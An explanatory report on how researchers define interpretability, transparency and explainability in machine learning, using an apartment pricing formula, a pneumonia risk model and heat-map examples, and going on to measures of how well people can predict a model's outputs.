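# Defining interpretability for AI systems: predicting outputs, following decision processes and detecting errors

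## What an AI model is, and what it means to understand one

Interpretability is the field of machine learning research that studies how far a person can understand a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, traces the field back to at least the early 1990s. It has grown fast, and Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, counted more than 20,000 publications from the preceding five years. Much of the interest comes from the use of these programs in settings such as hospitals and criminal courts. Researchers have never agreed, however, on what it takes to understand one.

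### Functions with learned parameters

A model, in this field, is a function that takes an input, such as the description of a flat, and returns an output, such as a price. Unlike a formula in a physics textbook, it has numbers that are learned from examples. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) starts with a flexible program that has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and compares them to knobs. Turning the knobs changes what the program does, and fixing them turns the program into a model. With the knobs set at random, a speech program is unlikely to recognise "Alexa" or any other word. A learning algorithm uses a set of examples to search for settings that make the program do what its makers want.

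Most of the older writing on interpretability, including *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), deals with supervised learning. In supervised learning, a model is trained on examples that pair an input with the right output, such as a scan with a diagnosis or a flat with its sale price. The trained model then produces outputs for new inputs. Models built this way vary greatly in how much there is to understand.

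At the small end is a linear formula, which multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, trained one for an experiment on how people use models, and it will serve as the running example here. Their data were flats on the Upper West Side of New York that changed hands between 2013 and 2015. The model has three learned numbers, which the researchers rounded to make them readable:

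price = $350,000 × (number of bathrooms) + $1,000 × (square feet) − $260,000

The predicted price of a flat with one bathroom and 726 square feet is $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000, or $816,000. The whole model fits on one line, and anyone can work out its predictions by hand. It is also fairly accurate, accounting for 82% of the variance in the sale prices.

A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of questions. A tree for pricing flats might start with whether there is more than one bathroom, move on to floor area, and end each chain of answers at a price. The learning algorithm picks the questions, the cut-off values and the prices. A tree can contain thousands of questions, but only a handful of them apply to any single flat, so, as Lipton points out, the size of a tree may grow much faster than the work of running one case through it. Small trees can also predict well. A list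 of if-then rules is a tree with all its branches on one side, and Rudin describes a list of three such rules, using only a person's age and number of past crimes, that predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool widely used in American courts that requires more than 130 factors.

A neural network passes its input through many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the results, applies a non-linear step such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes its output to the next layer. One output can take millions of multiplications, and *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, concludes that people have no chance of following the exact route from input to output. The number can now be much higher. Mistral (2026) lists its Mistral Large 4 at 1.05 trillion parameters,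 of which 52 billion are active at a time. Reading them all aloud at one per second would take about 33,000 years and teach the reader little. A weight deep inside a network has no meaning of its own comparable to "$350,000 per bathroom", because its contribution depends on the weights around it.

Lipton argues that a linear formula with enough inputs, or a deep enough tree, can be harder to understand than a compact network. A network can often work from raw data such as pixels, whereas a linear formula may match its performance only after specialists have prepared elaborate inputs that are hard to interpret. Researchers also disagree about how much less accurate simple models are. Rudin holds that on data organised into meaningful columns (age, income, number of late payments), simple and complex models often perform about equally well, and that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and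 interpretability is largely a myth there. She grants that networks have a major advantage in fields such as computer vision.

### Black boxes and explanations after the fact

Researchers call a model a black box when people cannot see or cannot follow how it turns inputs into outputs. Rudin distinguishes two causes. The function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or its owner may keep it secret. A company could end the secrecy by publishing its model, but publishing a trillion weights would not make the function less complicated. Even a very simple model can be a black box to someone who cannot see how it works. In the apartment experiment, some participants saw the formula and others saw only the price it produced.

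When a model is too complex to read, one option is to leave it as it is and apply a further method to it after training. The product is a post-hoc explanation, and three approaches recur throughout the literature:

- Feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs, for example by stating how much each fact about a loan applicant raised or lowered the score, or by marking the pixels of a photograph that most affected the label.
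- A simpler stand-in model, often a short linear formula, imitates the outputs of the complex one, either across the board or only for cases close to the one in question.
- Explanation by similar examples presents the known cases that lie nearest to the new one in the network's internal representation, so that a doctor sees which earlier tumours resemble this one by the network's measure.

All of these leave the original model, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged. But they add a second object that may not match the original. Rudin argues that if a stand-in reproduced the original's computation perfectly, nobody would need the original, so a stand-in that people use alongside a black box must be wrong about it somewhere.

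Post-hoc methods, like other approaches to interpretability, also differ in how much of the model they cover. Doshi-Velez and Kim call interpretability local when a person knows the reasons for one decision, such as the rejection of a particular loan application. They call it global when a person knows which patterns are present in general, such as the key features that govern how galaxies form. An applicant needs local understanding to contest a rejection, but checking a lender for bias requires global understanding.

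How much an explanation of one output helps a person understand the whole model depends on the kind of model. In the apartment formula, a bathroom adds $350,000 to the price of every flat, so a person who understands that part of one price understands it for all of them. In a decision tree, the questions applied to one flat fully explain its price but leave the other branches unexplored. An explanation of one output is even less helpful for understanding a neural network. Lipton warns that a map of the influential pixels in an image holds only for that image, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

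### Why accuracy on test data does not settle the matter

An obvious objection to trying to understand a model is that there is no need to if it does well on examples it wasn't trained on. Developers normally measure this by setting aside a random share of their examples, training the model on the rest, and checking how often it is right on the share they held back.

Lipton concedes part of this. If trusting a model meant only being confident that it performs well, a sufficiently accurate model would earn that trust and interpretability would serve no purpose. But people still ask for interpretability when they have the accuracy figures, so he infers that they want something the figures don't measure. He argues that the demand arises when the training objective differs from the real goal. Training rewards a model for matching the recorded outputs, but its users may care about more than that,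 or about something else.

Sometimes the real goal is hard to specify. Lipton's example is hiring, where an employer wants productive staff but must also act ethically and legally. Nobody knows how to write ethics or legality as a function for a learning algorithm to optimise, so the model optimises only for productivity. In other cases the goal is clear but the data are unrepresentative. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* imagines a set of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier trained on it might label everything orange a basketball, and it would still score well on the photographs held back for testing, because they come from the same set and contain no other orange objects.

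Caruana and colleagues reported a medical case in 2015 with the same structure and higher stakes. They trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the records was real. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they treated these patients earlier and more aggressively, and fewer of them died. The model had information about the asthma and the outcome but not the treatment. If a hospital had used it to decide who could wait, asthma patients would have lost the care that had kept them alive. Testing the model on held-back records could not have exposed the problem, since doctors had treated those patients the same way. According to *Goals of Interpretability*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, the researchers found the pattern only because they were working with an interpretable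 model. The chapter adds that such shortcuts often do not lower measured performance and may even raise it, as when a classifier separates wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

Doshi-Velez and Kim reach a similar position by a different argument. They trace the need for interpretability to incompleteness in how people have formalised a problem, which they distinguish from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, but they cannot do the same for a kind of failure that nobody thought to list. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanation where the problem is well understood and long tested, or where mistakes have only minor consequences, and they give sorting mail by postal code as an example.

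The mismatch argument gives a good reason to want more than a test score, but it does not show that a person who understands a model will notice what the score does not capture. How likely that is depends partly on what "understands" means.

### One price difference, three abilities

The apartment formula is small enough to show the whole problem. The model prices the one-bedroom, one-bathroom flat of 726 square feet at $816,000. It prices a one-bedroom flat of the same size with three bathrooms at $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000, or $1,516,000, which adds $700,000 for two more bathrooms in the same floor space.

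A person might be able to predict that difference. Anyone who knows that the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom can say, before seeing the new price, that two more bathrooms will raise it by $700,000. Seeing the formula is the easy way to learn the amount per bathroom, but someone who had watched the model price enough flats might work it out without the formula.

A person might also be able to identify which term produced the difference. For both prices, the model adds $726,000 for floor area and subtracts $260,000, so the entire gap comes from the bathroom term. This explains how the model got from the input to the output, and a person could work it out without having made a guess beforehand.

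And a person might see that the result is absurd. Hardly anyone would pay $700,000 extra for a second and third bathroom in a one-bedroom flat, especially when the bathrooms take up living space. The researchers invented the three-bathroom flat, but their data included a real one-bedroom flat with two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The model priced it at $1,190,000, $541,000 more than it sold for.

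The error arises because the model values bathrooms without taking account of bedrooms. Bathrooms are a good guide to price in ordinary flats, presumably because flats with more bathrooms tend to have more bedrooms and be more comfortable generally. Adding the number of bedrooms as an input would not be enough, because a formula that only adds up separate contributions gives a bathroom the same value whatever else the flat contains. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also built a version with eight inputs, including bedrooms, in which they kept the value of $350,000 per bathroom. It prices the three-bathroom flat at $1,475,960.

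Recognizing that the price is absurd requires knowledge of housing that the formula does not contain. An estate agent could object to the price without seeing how the model works, while a student who knew nothing about housing could do the arithmetic perfectly and identify the term responsible without noticing anything odd.

Published definitions differ on which of these people understands the model. The chapter *Interpretability* in an earlier edition of Molnar's textbook gives two. Tim Miller's definition is "the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision", which best fits the person who can name the bathroom term. The definition from Been Kim and colleagues is the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result, which best fits the person who predicted the $700,000. Doshi-Velez and Kim value explanations because they let people check whether the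 reasoning behind an output is sound, and they count better identification of errors among the signs of a good explanation. That standard best fits the person who objects to the price.

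## How interpretability is told apart from transparency and explainability

Writers disagree on how interpretability, transparency and explainability relate. Some treat interpretability as the general term and transparency as one kind of it. Others contrast interpretability with explainability, or use the two words interchangeably. The choice of definition matters in practice because a hospital that orders an "explainable" system might receive a short scoring rule or a neural network that attaches a coloured picture to each diagnosis, and its doctors could check very different things with each.

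### A property of the model, or something added to it

Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, uses interpretability as the umbrella term. He found that papers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and he sorted what they seemed to mean into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else a user can learn from the model.

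For Lipton, transparency in this sense requires some understanding of the mechanism, not just access to it. A person might understand the whole model at once, its separate parts, or the algorithm that trained it. Understanding the algorithm can include knowing how training will turn out. For a linear formula, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even with data that nobody has seen yet. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could offer a comparable guarantee for deep networks. Someone could know all about the training procedure and still know nothing about the particular formula it produced.

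A post-hoc explanation can be useful without revealing any mechanism. Lipton compares a model's user to a PhD student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser just names a conference, the student can't combine the adviser's knowledge with her own, even if the advice is good. She needs the adviser's reasons, which can help her without showing how the adviser's brain works. Some researchers call human decision-makers interpretable because people can explain what they do. Lipton answers that people are interpretable only in the post-hoc sense, since they have none of the three kinds of transparency.

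He also warns that the division is not absolute, because some post-hoc methods are meant to show what particular parameters do. Mechanistic interpretability, the search for the computations inside a network that produce its behaviour, falls between the two categories. Researchers apply it to a trained model, so it is post-hoc in timing, but they want to know how the model works.

Rudin makes nearly the same distinction but refuses to use one word for both sides. In an interview, SPIE's *Beyond the black box*, she describes interpretable machine learning as work with models constrained so that they can explain their own reasoning, whereas explainable AI usually tries to explain a finished black box. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a fuller definition from the 2019 version of Rudin's paper on high-stakes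 decisions. Under that definition, the constraint must make the model useful to someone or make it obey what people know about the domain. For instance, someone building a model of apartment prices might require that the price never falls when floor area grows and nothing else changes. An "explainable" model, on Rudin's definition, involves both a black box and a second model created to explain it.

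Lipton holds that a picture marking the pixels of a photograph that most influenced a network's output gives the network one kind of interpretability, while Rudin sees the need for such a picture as a sign that the network is not interpretable at all.

Rudin argues that a stand-in must be wrong about the original somewhere, and she also draws on experience. In AIhub's August 2026 interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she recalls working on New York's power grid, with cable records that went back to the 1880s. The black box she tried first led her to suggest repairs that made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the power engineers could see what the models were doing and helped her find faults in the models and the data. Accuracy then rose well above what the black boxes had achieved. Her recollection includes no figures and does not compare the simple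 models with a black box that had a good explanation attached. But it shows that Rudin wants interpretability to let people who know the subject catch errors.

Rudin also expects a simple model to be available, because for many data sets a large number of different models fit about equally well. Statisticians call these models the Rashomon set, and if the set is large, some of its members are probably simple. She tells AIhub that she and her collaborators have proved that, under very general conditions, noise in the data lets simple models do as well as complex ones. She accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little, as in advertising, and where a person can correct the result, as with the outline of an organ on a medical image. She says nobody knows how to make large language models interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability means for them.

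Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, adopts Rudin's distinction between interpretability and explainability but denies that the two approaches compete. He calls a model interpretable to the degree that a given person can understand its decision process "simply and only by considering the predictor in itself". Transparency is then an aspect of interpretability, and means that the person understands the role of each parameter and input and how they interact.

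Even a model that passes this test leaves out much about the data behind it. Leblanc illustrates this with Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that have nearly the same averages, correlations and fitted line but look very different on a graph. A person who has only the line cannot tell which data produced it. Similarly, the apartment formula does not show how many of the flats in its data had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which a buyer would want to know before trusting its price for a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. Additional methods can supply such information for simple models too, and a person can check the resulting explanation against the readable model itself. With a black box, Leblanc argues, the person must either trust the explanation blindly or check it against another explanation that needs the same trust.

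### One property with two names

Interpretability, for Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), is the ability to give a person an explanation or a presentation that they can understand. Because this definition already includes explaining, it gives explainability no separate meaning. It covers both a formula that people can read for themselves and a network that needs other software to describe it, provided that the person receives something understandable. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher note with some disapproval in *What is Interpretability?* (2020) that Tim Miller also equates interpretability and explainability.

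In *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical literature, Beisbart and Räz (2022) defend equating interpretability with explainability. They observe that neither computer scientists nor philosophers agree on a systematic distinction, and that computer scientists describe interpretability in terms of understanding and explanation anyway. So they would merge the two and work on what understanding is. They favour objectual understanding, which means understanding a subject matter as opposed to knowing the answer to one question about it. Someone who understands the model in this sense can answer many kinds of question about it, not just why it priced one flat at $816,000, and only some of those questions call for an explanation.

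Merging the terms is useful because it leaves open how a person comes to understand a model. But Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition does not require the presentation to match what the model computed. A clear but false account would satisfy it, so anyone who uses the definition needs faithfulness as a separate requirement.

Researchers disagree about how much that requirement should count. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, grants that explainable AI often gives people explanations they can interpret without a fuller, faithful account of the computation to support them. He thinks this is broadly the right approach, given how opaque networks are. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, object to equating explanation with post-hoc interpretability, because the simplification can mislead the public about what they call the normative features of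 a model.

The available counts are of little use for establishing which usage is most common. Leblanc charted, year by year, how many computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv had "interpretable" or "interpretability" in the title, and how many had "explainable", "explainability" or the abbreviation "XAI". He also searched abstracts for longer phrases such as "interpretable machine learning". He reads the curves as a sign that researchers are neglecting interpretable models and explaining black boxes instead. But these searches count words regardless of what they mean, and Leblanc himself notes that authors who write "interpretability" often mean what he calls explainability. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, sorts published work by how it relates the two terms, but chose the works for their relevance to the argument and says that the selection cannot support claims about prevalence.

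### What happened, how, and why

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework for managing AI risk, distinguishes the three terms by the questions they can answer: what happened in a system (transparency), how the system made a decision (explainability), and why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user (interpretability). NIST has announced that it is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

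Transparency here is the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to people who deal with it. It covers the model, the training data, the design decisions, the intended uses, and who decided to deploy the system and when. Explainability is a representation of the mechanisms underlying the system's operation. Interpretability is the meaning of the system's output in the context of its purpose.

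NIST's usage is nearly the reverse of Rudin's. She calls a view of the model's workings interpretability, whereas NIST calls it explainability. Two committee members could therefore agree that a system must be "interpretable, not merely explainable" even though one wants to see the formula and the other doesn't want to have to read it.

In a report published by NIST, Broniatowski bases this division on a psychological theory called fuzzy-trace theory. According to the theory, people store information in several forms at once, from exact detail to bare gist, and prefer to make decisions using the least precise form that still makes a meaningful distinction. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, an explanation would be that the car's program detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation for the driver is that the car needs to go to a mechanic. Different people therefore need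 different kinds of information. A developer who knows little medicine can use a detailed account of the mechanism to debug a medical model, but a doctor who knows little machine learning would probably find the same account confusing.

In his medical example, a model uses a patient's symptoms to estimate a 5% to 10% probability of bacterial infection and recommends against antibiotics. The explanation consists only of each symptom's weight and the multiplication and addition that produce the estimate. The interpretation is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help this patient, could have unpleasant side effects, and could harm other people if used unnecessarily.

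However, the model's calculation doesn't include side effects or harm to others. Those come from the medical knowledge of whoever wrote the interpretation. The patient gets a good reason for the recommendation but learns nothing about how the model reached it. The interpretation would be the same even if the model had learned the wrong weight for fever and produced its 5% by mistake. Rudin, quoted in The Next Web (2020), makes this distinction when she says that by explanation she means an understanding of how a model works, as opposed to how the world works.

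Still, the gist may help a person notice a different kind of error. Broniatowski imagines an expert physician who prescribes despite the recommendation because this patient is especially susceptible to bacterial infection. She could see, without looking at the model's weights, that the recommendation does not fit this patient. Broniatowski draws on decades of experiments on how people handle numbers and text, but he says the data he cites as direct support for separating interpretation from explanation are preliminary.

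### Five capacities in place of two words

Zhong finds three positions in the literature. Some authors hold that an interpretable model is explainable by default, because people can see its mechanism. Others hold that an explainable model is automatically interpretable, but that an interpretable one may not yield a valid explanation. A third group uses "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably.

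Zhong's own proposal, from October 2026, starts from two human activities. To interpret is to make sense of something for oneself, and to explain is to offer that sense to someone else, who must then interpret the explanation in turn. These activities can succeed or fail at several points, so Zhong defines five capacities:

- *Interpretability of data* is the degree to which an observer can give meaning to the inputs, their measurement and their constraints.
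- *Interpretability of a model* is the degree to which an observer can understand the structures or mechanisms that matter for a question.
- *Explainability of a result* is the capacity to construct an account of an output for a particular question and audience.
- *Post-hoc interpretability* is the capacity to derive information about a trained model by means of an additional method.
- *Interpretability of an explanation* is the degree to which the recipient can understand the account in context.

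Suppose a bank refuses a loan. Its analyst knows what every field in the application means, can read the scoring formula, and writes the applicant a letter that correctly sets out the reasons, but the applicant can't understand the letter. If one word covers all of this, the bank and the applicant could reasonably disagree about whether the system is interpretable. With five separate terms, they could agree that only the last capacity, the applicant's understanding, is missing, and that the remedy is a better letter. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, had similarly suggested that people say both which part of machine learning they want to explain and which part they are using to explain it.

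The framework's benefit is organizational. As Zhong says, none of the five capacities guarantees that an account is faithful or that it helps the person who receives it. The paper tests its framework by using it to describe existing methods. This can show that the categories are broad enough, but not that using them helps people understand models better.

### A tree, a heat map and a file of weights

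Three imaginary systems show where the definitions disagree. The first is a decision tree that prices flats according to whether they have more than one bathroom and whether their floor area exceeds 1,000 square feet, which gives four possible prices. The second is a neural network that labels photographs as wolf or husky and returns a heat map with each label, in which colour marks the pixels that most affected the result. The third is a language model with a trillion parameters. Anyone can download its weights, but its owner has published nothing about the training data. The table applies each set of definitions to the three systems. The judgements are this report's own, because the source papers did not judge these cases.

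| Scheme | Small decision tree | Image classifier with heat map | Language model with published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Transparent | Interpretable post hoc, not transparent | Not transparent; interpretable post hoc only if someone applies a further method |
| Rudin | Interpretable | Not interpretable: a black box with an explanation | Still a black box |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Interpretable, which is the same as explainable | Interpretable as far as people understand the map | Not interpretable from the weights alone |
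| NIST | Transparent and explainable; interpretable if the user knows what the price is for | Partly explainable; interpretable if the map helps the user see what the label means for the task | More transparent than before, but no more explainable or interpretable |
| Zhong | Interpretable model, and a result that is easy to explain | Post-hoc interpretability; whether the map makes sense to its viewer is a separate matter | More evidence for an analyst; low interpretability of the model |

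There is hardly any dispute about the tree as long as it stays small, but people disagree more about the heat map. At its best, a heat map shows that a model is relying on the wrong feature. Broniatowski reproduces one that showed a classifier using snow to tell wolves from huskies, so a developer who sees it knows what to fix.

But the same kind of picture can reassure people when it should not. Leblanc shows maps from two networks trained on images of handwritten digits. One network was trained with correct labels and the other with random labels, so the second had learned nothing about what digits look like. The maps were similar, and a person who saw them could easily conclude that both networks had learned to recognise the shape of a zero. Leblanc also repeats Rudin and her co-authors' comparison with an estate agent who says that the roof and the backyard determined the price of a house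 but doesn't say how. If being understandable is the only standard, the map from the useless network does as well as the map from the good one, which is a strong reason not to rely on Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition alone.

Whether publishing the weights makes the language model more transparent depends on the definition. Anyone with enough hardware can now run the model on any text and record every intermediate number. The system is therefore more transparent in NIST's sense, because more information about it is available, but it is still far from fully transparent because the training data and design decisions remain hidden. Publication by itself doesn't make the model more transparent in Lipton's sense, because it doesn't improve anyone's understanding of the mechanism.

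Beisbart and Räz point out that even scientists who know all of a model's parameters cannot easily match neuron activity to features they recognise in the data. This is why Rudin still considers the model a black box after its owner stops keeping it secret.

NIST narrows the gap a little by adding that "meaningful transparency" gives people information suited to their role and knowledge. A model's weights could be meaningful to a researcher who wants to change values inside the model and observe the effect on its output, but they would be useless to a person whose job application the model had rejected. Publication can therefore be necessary for understanding a model without itself providing that understanding. Nobody would notice the difference between publication and understanding with the apartment formula, because people can understand its three numbers as soon as they see them. This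 may be why people so readily use one word for both.

### Explanations that nobody understands

Erasmus and colleagues hold that a model's published weights already make its outputs explainable, however large the model is.

Erasmus and colleagues start from long-standing accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science. On one classic account, to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises, at least one of which is a law or resembles one. They apply this to an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density, and that agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time in testing. The premises are all the network's weights and connections, the numerical values of one mammogram, and the rule that the image goes to the most probable category. The network's classification follows from these by arithmetic, so they explain it. A bigger network needs more premises,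 but its classification can still be deduced from them. They make the same argument for three other accounts of explanation, including accounts based on causes and mechanisms, and conclude that complexity never makes an output less explainable.

Complexity does reduce understanding, which depends on the person. They therefore see the well-known trade-off between accuracy and explainability as one between accuracy and understanding. They use "interpretation" only for cases where a person takes an explanation that is hard to understand and produces another that is easier.

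One of their examples is a network that has learned to return the absolute value of any number, so that both 1 and −1 give 1. The full explanation uses the function *h*(*x*) = |*x*|. Somebody who only cares about positive inputs can replace *h*(*x*) with *x*, a local interpretation that is simpler and exactly right for those inputs but wrong for −1. Where no exact simplification exists, one can look for a simpler function *g* whose outputs stay close to those of the network *f*, for instance by keeping the sum of (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² over the inputs small. In both cases the new explanation has a definite relation to the old one. This suggests that somebody who offers a heat map as an explanation has to show how it relates to the full computation, which is a stricter test than whether viewers find the map clear.

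Beisbart and Räz are not persuaded by the distinction, which they call "rather stipulative". They note that computer scientists work hard to achieve explainability, which would be strange if every network had it from the start. Researchers who want an interpretable model are also usually trying to understand the model, rather than to simplify an explanation they already have. Erasmus and colleagues anticipated a related objection, that an explanation which enlightens nobody is not an explanation. They reply that people can explain things they do not understand, and that doing so is often part of learning.

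Beisbart and Räz's view seems closer to ordinary usage, since few people who ask for an explanation would accept a list of eleven million or a trillion numbers. But the disagreement is mostly about what to call an explanation, since both sides accept that a person can have the complete computation and still not understand it.

### Whether anyone needs the concept

According to Beisbart and Räz, the philosopher Maya Krishnan draws a more radical conclusion from the confusion in *Against Interpretability* (2020), that people should directly pursue the aims they hope interpretability will serve. These aims are to have grounds for relying on a model, to deal with bias and discrimination, and to combine human judgement with the machine's. She argues that each can be stated without mentioning interpretability. Erasmus and colleagues report that she also worries that the search for a definition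 reduces every problem with opaque models to making them more transparent, when other solutions exist.

Discrimination is a good example for her side. Leblanc, who thinks interpretability is clearly needed, concedes that removing a sensitive input such as sex does not make a model fair, because harmless-looking inputs can carry the same information in combination. A person who reads the model learns exactly how it uses postcodes, but not what can be inferred from them about the people who live there. Researchers mostly rely on statistics about a model's outputs to show that it is fair, and they can compute those for a black box too.

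Others take similar approaches. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, holds that opacity in medical models is a problem only insofar as it threatens the model's performance in new settings or good joint decisions by clinicians and machines. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that fair procedure, trust and the ability to contest a decision depend less on transparency than on what they call justifiability, an algorithm's ability to provide understanding of why its decision is correct. Their definition still requires understanding, but of the decision rather than the model, which brings it close to NIST's "why".

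Beisbart and Räz think Krishnan draws conclusions too quickly. They say understanding may be valuable in itself, although they admit that this is hard to establish for just any model. They also compare interpretability to money, which a person has reason to want even if she can list everything she wants to buy, because it helps her get all of it. The comparison works only if interpretability helps with many aims, and the fairness example shows that it sometimes helps less than people expect. Erasmus and colleagues answer that the existence of other solutions is no reason to stop defining interpretability, especially when so many writers confuse it with related terms. That justifies clarifying the vocabulary but does not show that anyone needs interpretable models.

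A better answer is that reading a model gives people a worthwhile chance to find failures they hadn't thought to test for. The pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low-risk, and researchers found this rule because they could read the model, though nobody had listed it as something to test. People can pursue an aim directly only if they can state it precisely enough to check whether a model meets it, so a set of separately named aims leaves out the chance to find unlisted failures.

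This answer also partly supports Krishnan's view. In the pneumonia case, it helped that people with medical knowledge could recognise a faulty rule when they saw one. Experimenters don't need to agree on what "interpretable" means to test whether a given group of people has that specific ability with a given model.

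## Predicting what a model will output

In a 2016 paper, Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo defined interpretability by how consistently a person can predict a model's result. This definition is unusually easy to test because a researcher can show someone an input, ask what the model will return, and compare the answer with the model's actual output. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, paraphrase the definition as predicting results "correctly and efficiently". Efficiency matters because a person with enough time could work out a large network's output by hand.

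Lipton calls this ability simulatability but sets a stricter standard for it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a person simulates a model by taking the input and the learned parameters and working through, in a reasonable time, every calculation that leads to the output. Someone who had learned to predict the apartment model's prices by watching it price two hundred flats might meet Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's standard, but not Lipton's. Many later researchers use Lipton's term without his requirement. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, without prescribing how.

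### Large models and long computations

Lipton notes that "simulatable" could refer either to a model's total size or to the length of the computation for one input, because a decision tree's size can grow much faster than the number of steps needed to run one input through it. A tree with twenty yes-or-no questions along every branch contains 1,048,575 questions, but a person answers only twenty of them to price a flat.

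In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) measured the length of a computation by counting the elementary operations a program performs to reach an answer. In their example decision tree, one input takes five questions and 17 operations and another takes ten questions and 32 operations, so the same tree can require about twice as much work for one input as for another.

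On either measure, a deep enough tree can be harder to simulate than a compact network. Lipton admits that a "reasonable" time is a matter of judgement, but he thinks human cognition is limited enough that people's estimates would differ by only a few orders of magnitude. Fifty million steps would be too many for anyone, though people may disagree about fifty.

The kind of step matters as well as the number. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected 334 responses to an online quiz about computer-generated formulas. Half the questions asked people to pick a formula's output or graph from four options, and the other half asked about properties such as whether its value stays within bounds. The researchers then fitted a score that combines the share of correct answers with how confident people were:

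score = 79.1 − 0.2 × (elements) − 0.5 × (operations) − 3.4 × (non-arithmetic operations) − 4.5 × (nestings of non-arithmetic operations)

Elements are the variables, constants and operations in the formula, and a sine or a square root counts as non-arithmetic. The apartment formula has nine elements and four operations, all arithmetic, so it loses less than four points. The sine of a square root has three elements but loses more than twelve. The score accounts for about half of the variation in the answers, and the respondents came mainly from university departments and social media. Still, the score suggests that a formula's length poorly predicts whether people can work out its value.

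Researchers often rely on size anyway. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 data sets. They classify decision trees as simulatable, along with symbolic regression, a technique that searches for a mathematical expression to fit the data. They used proxies such as tree size instead of asking people to simulate the models, because human judgements are subjective and hard to compare across kinds of model. That is understandable in a benchmark with over 14,000 model evaluations. But symbolic regression can return the sort of nested functions that Virgolin and colleagues' respondents found hard, so the classification may be wrong for a given formula.

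### Measuring a miss

People seldom predict a number exactly, so researchers measure how far off the guess is. The apartment experiment used the simulation error, |*m* − *u*|, where *m* is the model's output and *u* is the person's guess. For the apartment that the model prices at $816,000, guesses of $776,000 and $856,000 both have an error of $40,000. The error doesn't depend on the sale price, so a person who correctly predicts an absurd price from the model has an error of zero. Participants guessed best when they could see a formula with only two inputs.

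*The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (Pan and Zhang, 2021) calls a system B δ-interpretable by a system A on a given input if the distance between their outputs is smaller than a chosen limit, δ. If A is a person, B is the apartment model and δ is $50,000, a person who answers $776,000 for the $816,000 flat meets the condition. The paper extends the definition to a set of inputs by taking the share on which the condition holds. A person who meets it for 80 flats out of 100 understands the model to degree 0.8, and tightening δ to $10,000 could lower that figure but not raise it.

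The definition takes A's output to be A's own answer to the problem, so, read literally, it implies that a person who disagrees with the model does not understand it. For example, the apartment model overpriced a real one-bedroom flat by $541,000. An estate agent who valued that flat at its sale price would not count as understanding the model on this flat, even if she knew the formula and had predicted the error. To measure prediction, A's output must instead be the person's guess of what the model will return, and the condition becomes |*m* − *u*| < δ.

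The name "δ-interpretable" is also ambiguous. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) describes an earlier use by Dhurandhar and colleagues, in which δ is the factor by which information from a model improves a person's performance at a task.

### Two routes to the same answer

Barbiero and colleagues (January 2026) think most definitions of interpretability are too informal to test, and they restate the prediction requirement as a condition called inference equivariance. Suppose a lender's model receives two codes for each loan application. The first is 1 if the applicant has a job, and the second is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment. The model returns 1 to approve the loan or 0 to refuse it.

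A person can get from the application (1, 0) to a verdict in ordinary words in two ways. They can translate the codes into "employed, no missed payments" and then use their mental picture of the model to predict that it will approve. Or they can let the model compute its answer, 1, and translate that into "approved". Inference equivariance holds if both routes lead to the same verdict for every input.

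The lender's model has only four possible inputs, so anyone can check them all. But each additional yes-or-no feature doubles that number. A black-and-white image of 10 × 10 pixels has 100 such features, one per pixel, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible images, or about 10³⁰. A machine that checked a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years, and a person predicting each output by hand would need far longer.

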